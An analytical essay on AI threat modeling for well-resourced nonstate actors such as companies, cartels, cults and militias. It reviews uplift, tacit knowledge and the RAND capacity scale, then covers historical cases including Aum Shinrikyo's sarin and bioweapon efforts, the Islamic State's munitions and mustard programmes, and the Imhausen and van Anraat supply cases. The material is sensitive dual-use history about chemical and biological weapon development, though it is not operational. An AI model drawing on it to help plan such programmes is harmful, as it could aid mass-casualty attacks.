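# Threat modeling capable nonstate actors: companies, cartels and militias in the age of AI

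## Who stands between the lone attacker and the state

Threat modeling means working out in advance who might cause a harm, why, with what means, and what might stop them. Engineers do it for computer networks and governments for terrorism. AI developers now do it for their own products, because a system that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to make a chemical weapon. Their main worries are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

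Threat modeling focuses mainly on lone attackers, who have a grievance, a laptop and little money, and on states, which have weapons laboratories and decades of experience. Many organisations fall between the two, in a middle tier of nonstate groups that have industrial capacity but lack a state's weapons expertise. A chemical manufacturer, a drug cartel, a militia or a rich religious sect has money, buildings, staff and suppliers, but has probably never built a weapon of mass destruction. In principle, AI systems can provide the expertise these groups lack. How far they do so in practice depends heavily on the weapon and on what the group wants.

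### What goes into a threat model

Terrorism researchers commonly treat a threat as intent combined with capability. *Going Viral*, the Combating Terrorism Center's study of bioterrorism after COVID-19, classifies attackers by both. A full threat model has more parts, starting with the actor and its motive, which covers what the group wants and whether mass harm would serve that aim or undermine it. The model lists resources (money, premises, staff, equipment, suppliers) separately from expertise, because people who can run a factory may not know how to make a weapon work. Concealment covers how the group would hide its purpose from neighbours, banks and police. Consequence covers how many people an attack could hurt, and how badly. Safeguards are obstacles to the attack, from a supplier who turns down an order to a filter that blocks a chatbot's answer.

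Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that access to a model may raise an adversary's confidence of success, and so strengthen intent as well as capability. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, a year-long study of expert opinion on AI and weapons of mass destruction, argue that intent remains a decisive factor and that added capability does not automatically lead anyone to build or use a weapon. Better help with chemistry might therefore lead a group that had given up on such a weapon to try again, but it would make no difference to a group that never wanted one. There is little firm evidence on how groups make that choice. In *Designing Danger*, which introduces a set of case studies on complex engineering by violent nonstate actors, Ackerman (2016) observed that researchers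 had seldom compared such projects systematically.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases an actor's chance of success, speed or scale compared with what the actor could do without it. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine already finds gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming, although Ackerman and colleagues also count a large saving of time as uplift. Developers use different baselines. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. A moving baseline can hide danger, because if public tools improve every year, each new model seems to add little even as the total help available grows. The baseline also depends on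 the actor, since a firm with twenty chemists can do far more without AI than a student can.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not convey. Zhang's master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), uses the sociologist Harry Collins's three forms of it. Weak tacit knowledge is what somebody could write down but nobody has. Somatic knowledge is the physical skill of trained hands and eyes, and communal knowledge exists only among people who work together. AI systems can supply some tacit knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Newer models have since overtaken o3, but answering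 questions about an experiment is easier than doing it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may be falsely reassuring. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success is evidence against treating tacit knowledge as an absolute barrier, but it does not settle whether a lone attacker could make a virus or manufacture in bulk.

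Many chemicals, machines and research skills are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. This complicates AI testing because, as Ackerman and colleagues note, the prompts that would help a low-skilled attacker may be identical to those of an innocent beginner. Companies pose the same problem on a larger scale, because suppliers expect them to place bulk orders and ask technical questions.

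In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the seller verifies who the buyer is, who controls the buyer, and what the goods or services are for. The practice is familiar from banking, and sellers of chemicals, synthetic DNA and AI services can use it too. The obvious way to evade these checks is through a front company, which exists wholly or partly to hide the real buyer or purpose. If a customer passes, an AI developer may grant trusted access, which lets the customer use capabilities the developer blocks for everyone else.

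### Resources, weapons expertise and legal cover

Placing the middle tier requires three separate scales. The tier ranks high on resources, with enough money, floor space, staff and suppliers to run an industrial operation for months or years.

A middle-tier group has little weapons expertise. Its people may know chemistry, biology or engineering very well, but they have not designed, produced and delivered a weapon of the kind in question. Zhang calls such people "sub-experts", a term from the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for people who have advanced theoretical knowledge and a discipline of their own but no practical experience of developing weapons. She distinguishes them from novices and experts. A middle-tier group can usually hire sub-experts, but experts are scarce, and most of them work or once worked for governments.

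Legal cover is the protection that law and officials give to an activity. A state can classify its programme, shield its scientists from prosecution and tell customs officers to let its shipments through. A registered company has less cover, but its lawful business gives it good reasons to own a laboratory and buy chemicals. A cartel has no lawful cover and relies on bribery or control of territory instead. Actors in the middle tier therefore vary widely in how much legal cover they have, but none can get as much as a state.

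Ranking attackers on a single scale from novice to state means assuming that all three rise together. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, published one such scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how developers can prevent theft of the files that hold a model's learned abilities. The scale has five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprinted them unchanged.

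| Category | Team | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
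| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The list of actors puts the middle tier in OC3, since state resources such as legal cover enter only at OC4. But some groups in this tier exceed OC3 in money or headcount. By Zhang's figure, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme. That is nearly seven times the OC4 ceiling, though RAND's budgets are for a single operation rather than a whole programme. A mid-sized chemical company could put a hundred people on a project, which is the size of an OC4 team, but it might have nobody who had ever worked on a weapon.

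RAND acknowledges that it simplified by combining funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one scale. By definition, each category includes the capacities of all those below it. The scale also measures skill at breaking into computers, which a criminal group with money can acquire by hiring experienced intruders. It has no category for a group that can pay for staff at the OC4 level but has only a beginner's knowledge of weapons.

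Zhang replaces the ladder with six attributes that evaluators score separately: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the weapon's field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and time. A typical member of the middle tier would have thirty or more people under central command, its own facilities and over $1 million to spend, but only a moderate score on knowledge of the field. Zhang's worked examples, neither of which belongs to the middle tier, are a criminal group of five and a radicalised microbiology graduate using a shared university laboratory. Zhang argues that calling both "moderately capable actors" would obscure the fact that they need different tests. The six attributes do not include legal cover, which matters here because the main difference between a cartel and a company ordering the same goods is a legal one.

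### Hard cases

The clearest example in this category is a wealthy cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and premises but had to teach itself to make weapons. A drug cartel also qualifies. It runs production sites and an international supply chain, but its chemists have spent their careers on drugs. The definition deliberately leaves out motive, so a cartel counts whether or not it would want a weapon of mass destruction.

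This category includes chemical companies because of their capabilities, although nearly all of them are honest businesses and will remain so. A chemical company could be a supplier or a front, or it could employ a malicious insider. The category excludes contractors that build chemical weapons for a government, because they share the state's expertise.

A militia armed by a state is a borderline case. One way to decide is to ask what it could still make if the sponsor left. A militia with its own workshops and engineers stays in the middle tier even if it receives some finished rockets. If foreign officers supply, maintain and aim the weapons, the militia is closer to an arm of the state. The Islamic State counts as a nonstate group here because, although it governed territory and ran factories, it inherited no government weapons programme.

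A ransomware gang, which locks up victims' computer files and demands payment, is borderline too. Zhang puts the campaigns of Conti, one of the best-known gangs, in the $1 million to $10 million bracket. Such a gang already has the skills for cyberattacks, and OC3 describes it well in that domain. It has the money to buy chemical or biological weapons but no plant or laboratory to make them, and it would enter the middle tier for those weapons only by acquiring one.

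Whether a well-funded start-up counts as a capable nonstate actor depends on what it has bought with its money. A biotechnology firm with thirty staff and its own laboratory counts, but a software firm with the same bank balance doesn't, although it could within months by leasing space and hiring. Suppliers expect new firms to place first orders without any history, which gives start-ups an advantage over gangs.

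### The lone virus terrorist

In a TIME opinion article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (12 February 2026), Hersman and Nelson argue that AI safety work is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model", leaving threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. They add that a test about pandemic viruses is a poor guide to chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps, and that some developers publish results on pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. The point about chemicals is directly relevant to the middle tier because manufacturers and cartels already work with them.

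Good evidence supports the complaint. The Frontier Model Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, addresses a single scenario, "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which individuals or very small groups engineer viruses. Even Ackerman and colleagues, who want tests to distinguish between more and less capable attackers, illustrate the range with only a state and a small cell of homegrown extremists.

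Taken literally, though, the complaint is too strong. The Frontier Model Forum also noted that several members consider highly skilled people, whether in small groups or in moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026 and found that Anthropic's refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and Meta's to "a group with extensive resources". Four of the twelve describe no attacker at all. The others rarely describe an attacker with ample resources but little weapons expertise, and their wording tends to pair money with skill. Meta's phrase is one exception. Another was an earlier Anthropic threshold, which assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge.

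Low-skilled attackers are also a defensible priority. Ackerman and colleagues argue that they are more likely than capable groups to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm. Data on terrorist spending also support this priority. In the data Zhang uses, nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. But these figures cover only terrorists, not companies or cartels, which Hersman and Nelson also do not discuss as possible attackers.

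## Armed groups that built their own weapons industries

Most terrorist plots are cheap, but a few armed groups have spent years and a lot of money trying to make their own weapons. Their efforts are the best available evidence of how much a group can achieve with money and facilities but no state expertise. For chemical and biological weapons, the evidence comes mainly from Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, so any general lesson rests on very few cases.

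### Aum Shinrikyo's money, recruits and legal status

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of the cult's weapons work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his co-authors interviewed cult members in Japan, some of them on death row. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had previously questioned key members in detail about the biological programme, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical one, which had killed people. The interviews have weaknesses as evidence, because prison rules limited each one to an hour and forbade recording, the events had happened fifteen to twenty years earlier, and the head of the biological programme never spoke to the team.

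Aum began as a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in 1984. Danzig and colleagues count about 1,300 followers in mid-1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek writes that by 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and roughly two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Aum got its money from followers. Those who became monks or nuns gave the cult everything they owned, and a single initiation ritual could cost a new member thousands of dollars. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, puts the donations at hundreds of millions of dollars.

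Aum also had more legal cover than most violent groups. In 1989 the Tokyo authorities at first refused to register it as a religious corporation because parents had complained that it was taking in their under-age children. Members confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and in August the authorities registered it. Registration brought tax advantages and some protection from state interference. The cult bought land for a new compound in 1990 through a dummy company, and later used other companies to buy supplies.

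The cult's recruits were well educated, and some had worked in industry. Hideo Murai, who became head of its science ministry, had a physics degree and had worked in research and development at Kobe Steel. Kiyohide Hayakawa had planned golf courses and housing estates for a large construction firm. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done AIDS-related genetic research at Kyoto University's virus research centre. None of them had worked on weapons in these careers, so they were sub-experts in Zhang's sense.

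The group turned to violence over about a year and a half. When a follower drowned during training in September 1988, Asahara's inner circle secretly burned the body to protect the group's application for registration. Early in 1989 members killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave, and in November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara and two dozen followers ran for parliament in February 1990 in a campaign that cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 votes. After this humiliating defeat, he ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

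### A failed biological programme and a partly successful chemical one

The cult's first choice was botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria make. In 1990 members tried to release it near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. That autumn police arrested three leaders over the fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

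Asahara revived the programme in 1992, this time with anthrax. The cult had a vaccine strain, which does not make people ill, and its attacks in 1993 harmed no one. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Another attempt with botulinum toxin failed the same year. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded that the Americans had been exaggerating the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

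For years afterwards, many accounts made Aum's biological programme sound more successful than it was. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, checked every allegation, found that each supposed effort had either failed or never existed, and traced how the errors had spread from one author to the next. Scheu and Bleek, in *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, found the same problem with the story that the cult planned to use remote-controlled helicopters in chemical attacks. Dozens of sources repeat it, but nearly all the evidence comes from a single book. Much of the threat literature relies on Aum, so these errors can distort estimates of what a wealthy group can do.

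The chemical programme got much further. Tsuchiya was working in his own field, and the cult made sarin, a nerve agent. It also built a dedicated factory, known as Satyan 7. The first edition of the CNAS study, in 2011, concluded that the factory's methods had yielded a small amount of sarin. After further interviews, Danzig and colleagues corrected this in the second edition, which says the cult made considerable quantities in the laboratory but never reached factory production. The correction is important for judging the middle tier, because scaling up should be the easy part for a group with ample money and floor space. Nakagawa told the researchers that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He knew the programme well, but nobody can test his estimate. The cult seems to have recognised that it lacked experience, since it tried and failed to recruit Russian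 chemical weapons engineers in late 1994.

Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three indiscriminate releases of sarin within about a year. The first, in March 1994, was an attempt to kill the leader of a rival religious movement, but the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. On 27 June 1994 the cult attacked a residential district of Matsumoto, targeting judges hearing a case against it. Seven people died at the time and an eighth in 2008, and more than 500 were hurt. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway during rush hour. Thirteen people had died by the end of 1996, and more than 5,500 were injured. Scheu and Bleek explain that sources now give the toll as 13 or 14 because another victim died in March 2020, after almost 25 years bedridden with brain damage.

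Police raided the cult's buildings two days after the subway attack and made hundreds of arrests. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, they caught Asahara on 16 May, and 80 to 90% of the members left.

Analysts draw opposite conclusions from the death toll. Bergen stresses how low it was for an attack on a crowded, enclosed space by a cult with scientists and vast funds. He calls Aum's product a weapon of mass disruption rather than mass destruction. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack showed. Members expected a police raid and prepared the attack in haste, which probably saved lives. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* treats the cult as proof that such weapons are not beyond nonstate groups. That is plainly true of sarin in laboratory amounts, but Aum is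 evidence against it for biological weapons.

### Tacit knowledge in the Aum case

With the same leader and the same money, the cult managed to make chemical weapons but not biological ones. Danzig attributed the difference to practical skill, as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Endo had a respectable scientific background, but he was a virologist and the cult was working with bacteria, a mismatch that someone reading his CV might have missed. Nicolò Miotto of the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, also names missing tacit knowledge as the main reason for the biological failure.

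For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that biological weapons programmes depend more on specialised knowledge than on equipment, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably. Passing that knowledge between people requires stable teams, good management and free discussion. A covert programme has trouble providing these because the measures that hide it also keep its scientists from learning from one another. Even states with enormous budgets rarely got the results they expected from their programmes.

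Aum fits this account well. A small inner circle did almost all the important work, even driving the vehicles in attacks. Danzig and colleagues write that this kept the programmes secret but cut them off from the skills of outsiders and of thousands of other members. They expect any group that tries to develop such weapons to face the same trade-off. The cult also insisted on doing many things itself when buying would have been quicker, partly to stay hidden and partly because it believed its own way was faster and cheaper.

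There are two reasons not to attribute the cult's biological failure entirely to a lack of tacit knowledge. First, Bleek, who stresses the importance of such knowledge, also calls the failure overdetermined. The cult probably never had a harmful organism, and if it had obtained one, it would have faced several further obstacles, any of which could have stopped it. Removing one obstacle, for example by giving Endo a patient expert to consult, might therefore have changed nothing. Second, the chemical programme needed tacit knowledge too. Tsuchiya had acquired his at university, so the cult overcame this barrier without knowing it when it recruited him. He could not supply the engineering experience needed to run a factory, and the cult got stuck again at that stage.

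### The Islamic State's factories

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. After seizing much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, it fielded about 30,000 fighters, drew recruits from around the world, and controlled a population larger than New York City's, which it could tax at will. It also ran the police in its territory, so it did not have to hide its workshops from them.

Islamic State had planned for arms production before it took most of its territory. HSToday, a US homeland security news site, quotes a document from 2013 or earlier in which one of the group's ideologues called for local arms factories to free it from "the monopoly of arms dealers". The best evidence of what followed comes from Conflict Armament Research, a London-based organisation that traces weapons in war zones. Defense Mirror's *Islamic State Adopts Practices Similar To National Military Forces To Manufacture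 Weapons* (2016) reported that the organisation's team entered eastern Mosul with Iraqi forces in November 2016 and documented six manufacturing sites in six days. Islamic State had set up a Central Organisation for Standardisation and Quality Control, which issued specifications for munitions and checked that workshops followed them.

According to The Cipher Brief's *ISIS Is Producing Weapons Like an Industrial State*, output ran into the tens of thousands, and managers kept inventories and forecast production. The investigators described a "complex, centrally controlled industrial production system" and, according to Iraq Oil Report's *Islamic State made weapons in Mosul up to military standards*, found the work too precise to call improvised. Raw materials came through a supply chain from Turkey. One of the investigators told the German broadcaster DW that the machining was good and that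 most of the group's commanders were former Iraqi military or intelligence officers. Such officers would know how an army specifies and orders its ammunition. The group may also have benefited from work done outside its territory. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Operation Marksburg* describes an Australian prosecution that tried to show this. Police had found similarities between one supporter's private research and weapons documented in the field, which made a link possible but did not establish one.

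Its chemical weapons were much cruder. The Islamic State's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led operations against the network, the people who died were killed by the blasts, not the chlorine. The Islamic State also used chlorine, then recruited a specialised team to make mustard gas, a blistering agent used in the First World War. Miotto writes that in 2015 it became the first terrorist group to both produce a banned chemical warfare agent and build the means to fire it. He counts at least 76 chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and 2017, with relatively few casualties. Bergen reports that the mustard gas was weak compared with what armies had used a century earlier.

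A joint body of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on chemical weapons, confirmed some of these attacks. It held the Islamic State responsible for mustard attacks on two Syrian towns, Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The evidence for most of the 76 attacks is weaker, and much of it comes from a battlefield where several sides had reasons to accuse one another.

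US forces targeted the programme's specialists. In January 2015 an air strike near Mosul killed a man known as Abu Malik, whom US Central Command described as a chemical weapons engineer who had worked at a production plant under Saddam Hussein. Early in 2016 American special forces captured Sleiman Daoud al-Afari, another senior figure in the programme. These losses did not end the programme, which produced mustard from 2015 to 2017, but they may have kept the quality low because the team had so few experts. Their effect is hard to separate from that of losing Mosul, which Iraqi forces retook in July 2017, because the chemical attacks ended at about the same time.

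Abu Malik's career also makes the distinction between a nonstate group and a state less clear. The Islamic State inherited a few people from a government weapons programme that had closed more than a decade earlier, but they weren't enough to rebuild it.

The supply of skilled people best explains the gap between the group's munitions and its chemical weapons. Any industrial city has machinists, foundry workers and mechanical engineers who need to learn only a little to make a mortar round. They also find out quickly whether a batch is any good, because soldiers at the front are using it. Few people anywhere have made a chemical weapon. Miotto attributes the programme's limits mainly to this shortage, saying few members had the technical knowledge to go beyond low-grade mustard. A standards office can't make up for the shortage, because it can only spread methods that somebody already knows.

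The group did use its scarce knowledge remotely. In a plot that Australian authorities uncovered in 2017, it sent operatives instructions online for making a toxic chemical and smuggled materials to them, including explosives, without detection.

### The Tamil Tigers and a weapon of opportunity

In 1990 the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, separatists who fought the Sri Lankan government for a quarter of a century, attacked an army base at East Kiran with chlorine. Miotto calls the attack the first instance of modern chemical terrorism. The Tigers had no chemical weapons programme. They wanted to capture the base, and chlorine was a commercial chemical they could get locally.

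The Tigers were very capable in other respects, and they went on fighting until 2009. They used chemicals, some of them non-lethal, on a few later occasions with mixed results, but never relied on them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs have a similar history. Such opportunistic attacks are the easiest chemical attacks for a middle-tier group because they require neither tacit knowledge nor a research budget, but they have generally done less damage than the same fighters could do with explosives.

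This case is awkward for a threat model because analysts who look for programmes, with recruited scientists, unusual purchases and failed tests, would not have seen the attack coming. Industrial chemicals are so widespread that far more groups could do something similar than could do what Aum did.

### Ackerman's comparison of six engineering projects

Chemical and biological weapons are an unusually hard test. Armed groups have built many other complicated things, and Gary Ackerman's 2016 journal issue, *Designing Danger*, set out to compare some of them. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the research. Contributors worked from a shared definition of complex engineering and a common set of questions, so that a final article could compare the cases. START, the terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland where Ackerman then worked, lists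 six:

- the Provisional IRA's mortars
- Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and nuclear programmes
- the submersibles and submarines of the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla movement
- the radio network that the Zetas, a criminal organisation, built across Mexico
- Hamas's attack tunnels from Gaza into Israel
- the nuclear smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist

In the closing article, *Comparative Analysis of VNSA Complex Engineering Efforts*, Ackerman (2016) concludes that at least some violent nonstate actors are capable of "some genuinely impressive feats of engineering" even though they work in secret while security forces hunt them. He divides the findings into the decision to start, how the group carries out the work, and the outcome.

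He proposes that a group is most likely to take up complex engineering when its situation changes, its existing technology cannot cope, and it cannot get what it needs from outside. This arguably describes the IRA, the FARC and the Zetas. Such groups look for a machine to solve a problem they already have, but Aum started with the choice of weapon. Asahara asked his followers which poison was the most powerful, and the programme followed from the answer. *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars*, one of the issue's case studies, describes development that lasted almost as long as the organisation was active, driven by tactical need and helped by good organisation and access to materials, expertise and places to work. A group that keeps using its weapon can keep improving it, but Aum had only a handful of attacks to learn from and often misread the results.

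Ackerman hypothesises that the groups most likely to carry out the work and succeed share five traits. They like taking risks, can devote substantial resources for a long time, have a specialised unit doing research in a fairly safe place, persevere after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or can easily get it. Aum's two programmes had much the same risk appetite, budget, premises and persistence. They differed most in access to expertise, which fits the difference in their results. The Islamic State's two weapons industries also shared a territory and a treasury, and again the better one drew on skills that were easier to find.

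Ackerman presents all this as hypotheses for other researchers to confirm, and the study's design supports no more than that. Every group in it had attempted something ambitious, so the comparison can't show how many groups with the same traits never tried. Most of the projects worked, but that may reflect the choice of cases more than how armed groups generally fare. Mortars, tunnels, boats and radios draw on ordinary trades, so success with them is weak evidence about whether a group could make nerve agents. The Khan network fits the middle tier least well, because its founder had run part of a state's nuclear programme and was selling what he had learned there.

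### Disagreement over what held these groups back

Some scholars attribute Aum's failures to the cult itself. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, the case study in Ackerman's issue, point to "unchecked fantastical thinking", self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for designs for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, gives weight to the technical difficulty but adds that cults may be the worst kind of organisation for this work, since a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. According to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara's absolute authority got the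 programmes started and funded quickly but put decisions in the hands of people poorly placed to make them, and leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please him.

Others, among them Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Miotto, think the main problem was a lack of expertise. If bad leadership was the main problem, a sober, well-run organisation with Aum's money could have done far better, and there are many more such organisations than doomsday cults. If the problem was expertise, even a well-run group would still have needed the right specialists.

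The evidence slightly favours expertise. Asahara was as capricious about chemistry as about biology, but his chemists still made a nerve agent. The Islamic State's arms managers ran an orderly bureaucracy with far more people and territory than Aum, but its chemical weapons were less advanced than those a few graduates had made in Japan. Discipline and scale evidently did not make up for the missing specialists. But the Islamic State was also fighting on several fronts under constant air attack, and had about three years before it lost its main city, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of missing specialists from the effects of war and limited time.

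Danzig and colleagues also emphasise the cult's persistence, so their conclusions are less comforting than those of scholars who focus on its blunders. Repeated accidents did not deter the cult, and its eventual success with sarin came amid years of failures. They therefore warn against treating a group's failed attempts as a reason to relax. Bleek agrees that a failed attack may be a sign of a more effective one to come.

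Japanese police were remarkably lax with Aum and missed several chances to stop it, according to the CNAS study. Even so, their occasional investigations, or just the expectation of one, made the cult suspend its weapons work more than once. Even the 1990 arrests, which were over a land deal, led the cult to dismantle its chemical and biological facilities. The Islamic State was safe from such interruptions while it held territory, and it took a military campaign to close its factories.

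## Companies as suppliers, fronts and unwitting holders of dangerous capability

Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State both had too few people who knew how to make chemical weapons. Ordinary companies employ chemists and engineers with much of the necessary knowledge, and a few companies have sold it. A company can knowingly supply a weapons programme, export dangerous goods without carefully checking the buyer, act as a front for someone else, or join other firms in selling a whole programme. Most of the well-documented cases date from the 1980s to the early 2000s, and the customer was almost always a government.

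### Knowing suppliers: Imhausen-Chemie and Frans van Anraat

In the 1980s Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in the West German town of Lahr, helped Libya build a plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, that could make chemical weapons. According to Time's *West Germany The Wages of Death*, the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, accepted a $150 million contract in 1984, supposedly for pharmaceuticals and insecticides, and made a $12 million profit. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, reconstructed the scheme from press reports. Imhausen built a real factory in Hong Kong and gave it the same project name as the one in Libya, so several suppliers thought they were equipping the Hong Kong site. Toshiba supplied a power station for Rabta, believing it was for a desalination plant. Zanders adds that Imhausen and IBI, the engineering company that passed it the Libyan orders,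 were both struggling to survive when they signed their contracts in 1986.

According to the West German federal government's report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1989), its embassy in Moscow forwarded a tip in July 1985 that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project whose real destination might be Libya. Specialists working on the project had become suspicious because the customer made unusual requests and kept the site secret. Officials checked and found that Imhausen had never applied for an export licence. The BND, the foreign intelligence service, correctly replied that Imhausen had the expertise to supply any kind of chemical plant, including one for warfare agents, but that many other German companies did too, so nobody could pick out Imhausen by its capabilities.

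Customs investigators began covert inquiries in August 1988 and for months found no illegal export, partly because the law did not cover some of what Imhausen had sold. Under a November 1984 contract worth 32.4 million marks (about $11 million at the time), it had supplied a related Hong Kong company with the know-how for a multipurpose chemical plant. Exporting such know-how required no licence. German engineers who went to Libya and advised on building a chemical weapons plant committed no offence either.

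How much the government should have known is disputed. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, a speech to the US Senate, Helms (1989) counted 24 BND reports on Libyan chemical weapons before the story reached the front page of the New York Times on 1 January 1989. "They knew a lot and they knew it early," he concluded. The West German government had already said that its information on German firms was too vague to act on until July 1988. Helms's count overstates the case, since several of the 24 reports were about other sites. Zanders notes that the BND believed for more than five years that there was a weapons plant at Abu Kammash, also in Libya, before withdrawing the claim in October 1988. But the 1985 tip, which Helms misdated to 1984, correctly identified the company, the cover and the country. Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January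 1989, twelve days after the front-page story.

In 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison. Time reported that prosecutors could charge him only with tax evasion and breaches of export law, and that he admitted realising soon after taking the contract that the plant was for nerve gas. JTA's *West German Gets Five-year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant*, however, says he refused to tell the court whether he knew. The following year the court sentenced the company's chief chemist to 16 months and two engineers to 14 months and a suspended 10 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

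The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold goods rather than know-how. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* summarises the judgments against him. Between 1984 and 1988 he bought a key ingredient of mustard gas in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. For most of that period he was Iraq's only supplier. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Kurdish villages, killing thousands.

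A district court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in December 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years. In 2007 the appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, calling him "driven by naked greed", as Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007) reported. Both courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove the necessary intent. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the case had lasted so long. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), the court found his participation intentional partly because he kept supplying Iraq after the 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people.

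Under Dutch law an accomplice's help "need not be indispensable" and only has to make the crime easier, so van Anraat could not escape liability by arguing that Iraq might have found another dealer. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reported that the trial judge made the same point. The judges put aside the question of what Iraq could have done without him. That is sensible for assigning guilt, but a threat model has to address the question because uplift depends on the answer. His years as sole supplier suggest that replacing him would have been hard, though other companies were selling the same chemical in the region.

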